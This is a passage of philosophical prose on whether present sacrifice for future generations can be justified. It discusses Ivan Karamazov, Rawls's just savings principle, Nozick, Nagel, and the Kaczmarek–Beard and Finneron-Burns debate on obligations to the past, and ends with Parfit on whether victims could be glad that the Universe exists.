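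Ivan says he hasn't suffered merely to "manure the soil of the future harmony for somebody else". He wants to be there when everyone finally understands what it was all for. He seems to want compensation, but imagining it doesn't satisfy him. He pictures a day when the dead rise, the mother embraces the general, and the boy joins them in declaring that God is just. Ivan says the mother may forgive the general for her own suffering, but has no right to forgive him for her son's. Punishing the general wouldn't help, because the dogs have already killed the boy. So Ivan "most respectfully" returns his ticket to the harmony.

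Ivan's reason differs from that of Crisp's pessimist, who thinks some agony is so bad that no amount of good can outweigh it. Ivan says the harmony isn't worth the girl's tears because nobody has atoned for them, and a larger harmony wouldn't atone for them either. He sees that if he lived to see the harmony, he might praise God with everyone else, but he doesn't want to, and he refuses in advance while he still can. Like Stevie's parents in Harman's example, he can foresee being glad later without counting that as a reason now.

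Ivan then asks Alyosha to imagine designing a world in which everyone will eventually be happy, but only if he tortures one small child to death. Alyosha says he wouldn't agree. He also can't accept that the people he was building it for would agree to be happy on those terms. Most readers probably give the same answers, but the example is about what an architect is allowed to do. Someone could think the happy world would be better than no world and still refuse to torture a child for it, as a surgeon may refuse to kill one patient for organs that would save five.

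Nobody living today can make the architect's choice about the past. The general has already killed the boy, and giving up the harmony would not bring him back. Ivan's question does apply to what we do next, because some projects would use people as the architect uses the child. It applies less directly to vaccinating millions of children, even if the vaccine will probably kill one of them. The programme doesn't need that death to work, and every child had a better chance of living with it than without it.

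### Separate lives

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that such trades go wrong in general because utilitarians apply to a whole society a way of choosing that makes sense for one person. It is sensible to put up with a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit. In a society, those who suffer and those who benefit may be different people, and Rawls concludes that utilitarianism doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons. Robert Nozick makes a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He says there are only individual people, with no social entity that bears a sacrifice for its own later good, and someone who has to suffer for others gets nothing that makes up for it in the only life he has.

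Consequentialists reply that somebody still loses if we refuse the trade. Suppose a town can either make a thousand labourers spend a miserable year digging a sewer or lose a hundred children to cholera over the next decade. If the council refuses to build the sewer because nothing will compensate the labourers, the children who die are also separate persons whom nothing will compensate.

This is right, and it shows that the separateness of persons isn't a reason to reject every uncompensated loss. But we can take separateness seriously and still save the children. Thomas Nagel suggested in *Equality* (1979) that we compare people's claims one at a time. Each child would lose far more by dying than any labourer would by digging for a year, so this method favours building the sewer. It counts against imposing a large loss on one person to give many others small gains. If one person loses 50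 units so that a million others gain 0.001 each, the gains total 1,000, but nobody gains anywhere near 50.

The consequentialist reply is also weaker for the distant future than for the sewer. If the council does nothing, particular children who are alive or will soon be born will die. But if people today refuse to make sacrifices for the Growing Future, its inhabitants will never exist, so the refusal leaves none of them worse off. On Parfit's view, the outcome could still be much worse because we would have failed to give anyone those existential benefits, but no one would bear the loss as the children would. So it is harder to defend imposing great hardship to create extra happy lives than to prevent disease or future lives full of suffering.

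### Rawls's rule for saving

If some sacrifice for later people is fair, we need to know how much. Rawls mentions Kant's puzzle about the building and Herzen's remark that people who come later profit from earlier work without giving up as much. He thinks the sense of unfairness behind them is natural but misplaced. Earlier generations can leave things to later ones, who can't send anything back, and since nobody can change this, it is neither just nor unjust. But the amount each generation has to save can be just or unjust.

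Rawls asks which rule for saving people would choose if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. He first assumed that they cared about their descendants. He later dropped this assumption and said they should choose the rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Someone who might turn out to be poor wouldn't want a rule that took half her income to enrich later people who would be much richer than her anyway. But she also wouldn't want her ancestors to have saved nothing, because then she would inherit no schools or courts.

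The result is the *just savings principle*. Each generation should preserve its just institutions and its gains in culture and knowledge, and put aside a fair amount for the next. The aim is a society in which just institutions are secure and people can exercise their basic liberties in practice. Poor generations save little and richer ones save more. Villagers with an income of 100 might put 3 towards a school, and their grandchildren, with an income of 400, might put 40 towards a hospital. Once just institutions are secure, people need only keep them working and replace what wears out.

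Rawls doesn't think this point requires great wealth. He says that beyond some level wealth is more likely to be a hindrance, and that people want meaningful work in free association with others. His rule therefore avoids the trouble with optimal saving, where a longer future can always be a reason to save more. It also avoids Herzen's complaint, because each generation does its share for a purpose that people can recognise and reach, and after that nobody has to sacrifice for later generations. The Steady Future would satisfy the principle if its institutions were just. Successors in the Growing Future could go on accumulating, but under this principle justice wouldn't require it.

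Rawls admits that the first generation to save still gains nothing from the process, and it is probably also the poorest. He doesn't apply his usual concern for the worst-off between generations, because later people can do nothing for earlier ones. But the first savers could have kept what they saved, so they have a real complaint if they are required to save much. The low saving rate for poor generations weakens this complaint but doesn't remove it.

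Another objection is that people in a just society may still die of diseases that more research could cure. If they stopped investing in medicine, it would be strange to say that they had done everything they should. Rawls could answer that he is describing only what justice between generations requires, and that people may have other reasons to do more. He could also say that if a new plague threatened to destroy just institutions, those institutions would no longer be secure, and people might have to start saving again. But that would be a reason for particular kinds of medicine and defence, not for endless growth in every power.

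### What the living may owe to the dead

People who made sacrifices in the past may also have a claim on the living. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard suppose that everyone agrees to let humanity die out. They argue that this would wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity and whose sacrifices would then have achieved less. They are replying to people who think it couldn't be wrong because nobody would be left to complain.

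Kaczmarek and Beard compare this with an organ donation. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, though he has no duty to do so and it will shorten his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. Most of us think Jeff has wronged Michael, not merely been foolish. They conclude that if someone makes a great sacrifice that duty doesn't require, because she reasonably thinks it will enable somebody else to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs her by not promoting that good.

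Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it isn't clear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that we could betray the trust of the dead, since we never agreed to anything with them. If someone gives their neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, and the neighbours buy a new kitchen instead, Finneron-Burns thinks the neighbours have betrayed no trust.

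Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the donor trusts her neighbours to respond to good reasons, and that this trust doesn't require an agreement. They think the neighbours betray this trust but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen could be too great a sacrifice to ask. They also think sacrifices can be worthwhile to different degrees, and that how much we owe depends on the difference we could make, how much we would have to sacrifice and how willing we would be to make that sacrifice anyway. On their view, nobody has to give up more than the original benefactor did.

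This makes the view more plausible, but less useful for deciding how long humanity should go on. Some women went to prison to win votes for women. Their sacrifice may become a little more worthwhile with every generation of women who vote, but it is hard to believe that we would wrong them if our descendants stopped after a million years rather than two million. And if each generation makes new sacrifices to honour the old ones, it creates new claims on the next, so the number of people who are owed something keeps growing. The limit on what anyone has to give up keeps this from becoming unbearable, but it doesn't end the process.

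The account also leaves out most of the people who suffered, because it covers only those who *chose* to give something up for others. The miners of Laurion didn't choose to make Athens rich, and the boy in Ivan's story didn't die for any future harmony. We may owe it to them to remember what happened and to stop it from happening again, but we can't say that letting humanity die out would waste their gifts.

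Finneron-Burns's other main objection is that the argument assumes that coming into existence can benefit people. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that they assume this, but deny that it begs the question. They claim only that failing to create people makes past sacrifices less worthwhile, not that we must create people for their own sake. They add that we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped prevent nuclear war, even though many of us would never have been born if the war had happened. This is some evidence that we can think of our existence as a benefit. But we could also be grateful to them for saving our parents, or millions of other people who were already alive.

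Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that if humanity died out soon, it would leave important business unfinished. We could regret this even if nobody had ever made a sacrifice, much as we might regret that a composer died with half a symphony written. The idea fits projects with an end point, such as wiping out a disease or ending slavery. It gives humanity a reason to continue until it has finished them, but not forever. If we also count open-ended pursuits such as science, some business will remain unfinished whenever humanity ends, so a later end wouldn't help. Some projects, such as conquering a neighbouring country, are better left unfinished, so we would have to judge which projects are good before we could say that we owe it to anyone to continue them.

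### Whether the victims could be glad

Parfit hoped that a wonderful future would give even those who suffered most reasons to be glad that the Universe exists, without justifying their suffering. This can look inconsistent, because if a woman who died under torture has reason to be glad that the Universe exists, and her torture is part of that Universe, she may seem to have reason to accept the torture.

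But Parfit's claim is consistent, because people can be glad of a whole without approving of every part. Someone may be glad that her country exists and still condemn a massacre that its founders carried out. If the successors' wonderful lives could have come about without the torture, the victim could be glad of them and still wish that nobody had tortured her. If they couldn't, to be glad overall she would have to prefer a universe that includes her torture to no universe at all. That is much more to ask of her, but even if she did prefer it, it wouldn't follow that the torturer had acted rightly or that anything had compensated her.

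It is harder to say how strong the torture victim's reasons to be glad would be. A dying woman may be very glad that her grandchildren will be safe, though their safety doesn't make up for her illness. But she loves them, and the torture victim has no such connection to strangers a million years later. The victim's reason would be one that anybody has, that those strangers' lives are good. Even one happy afternoon anywhere gives everyone *some* reason to be glad, but Parfit presumably meant more than that.

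Suppose the Universe is worth +1,000 on balance and a victim's own life was worth −50. Impartially, she has more reason to be glad than sorry, but from her own point of view she has strong reason to wish that she had never existed, and none of the +1,000 goes to her. Parfit argued in the first volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that people have reasons of both kinds and that we can compare them only roughly. If so, she could reasonably be glad or reasonably refuse, as Ivan does. Parfit's claim allows for either response, since he wrote only that the victims would have reasons to be glad.

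Some of those who suffered most could not have been glad about any good that came later. A baby who died in pain, or a gazelle that a lion ate alive, never understood that there was a universe, let alone that it might one day contain something wonderful. Other people can be glad or sorry about a world in which this happened, but they can't be glad on the baby's behalf, for much the same reason that the mother in Ivan's story can't forgive on her son's behalf.
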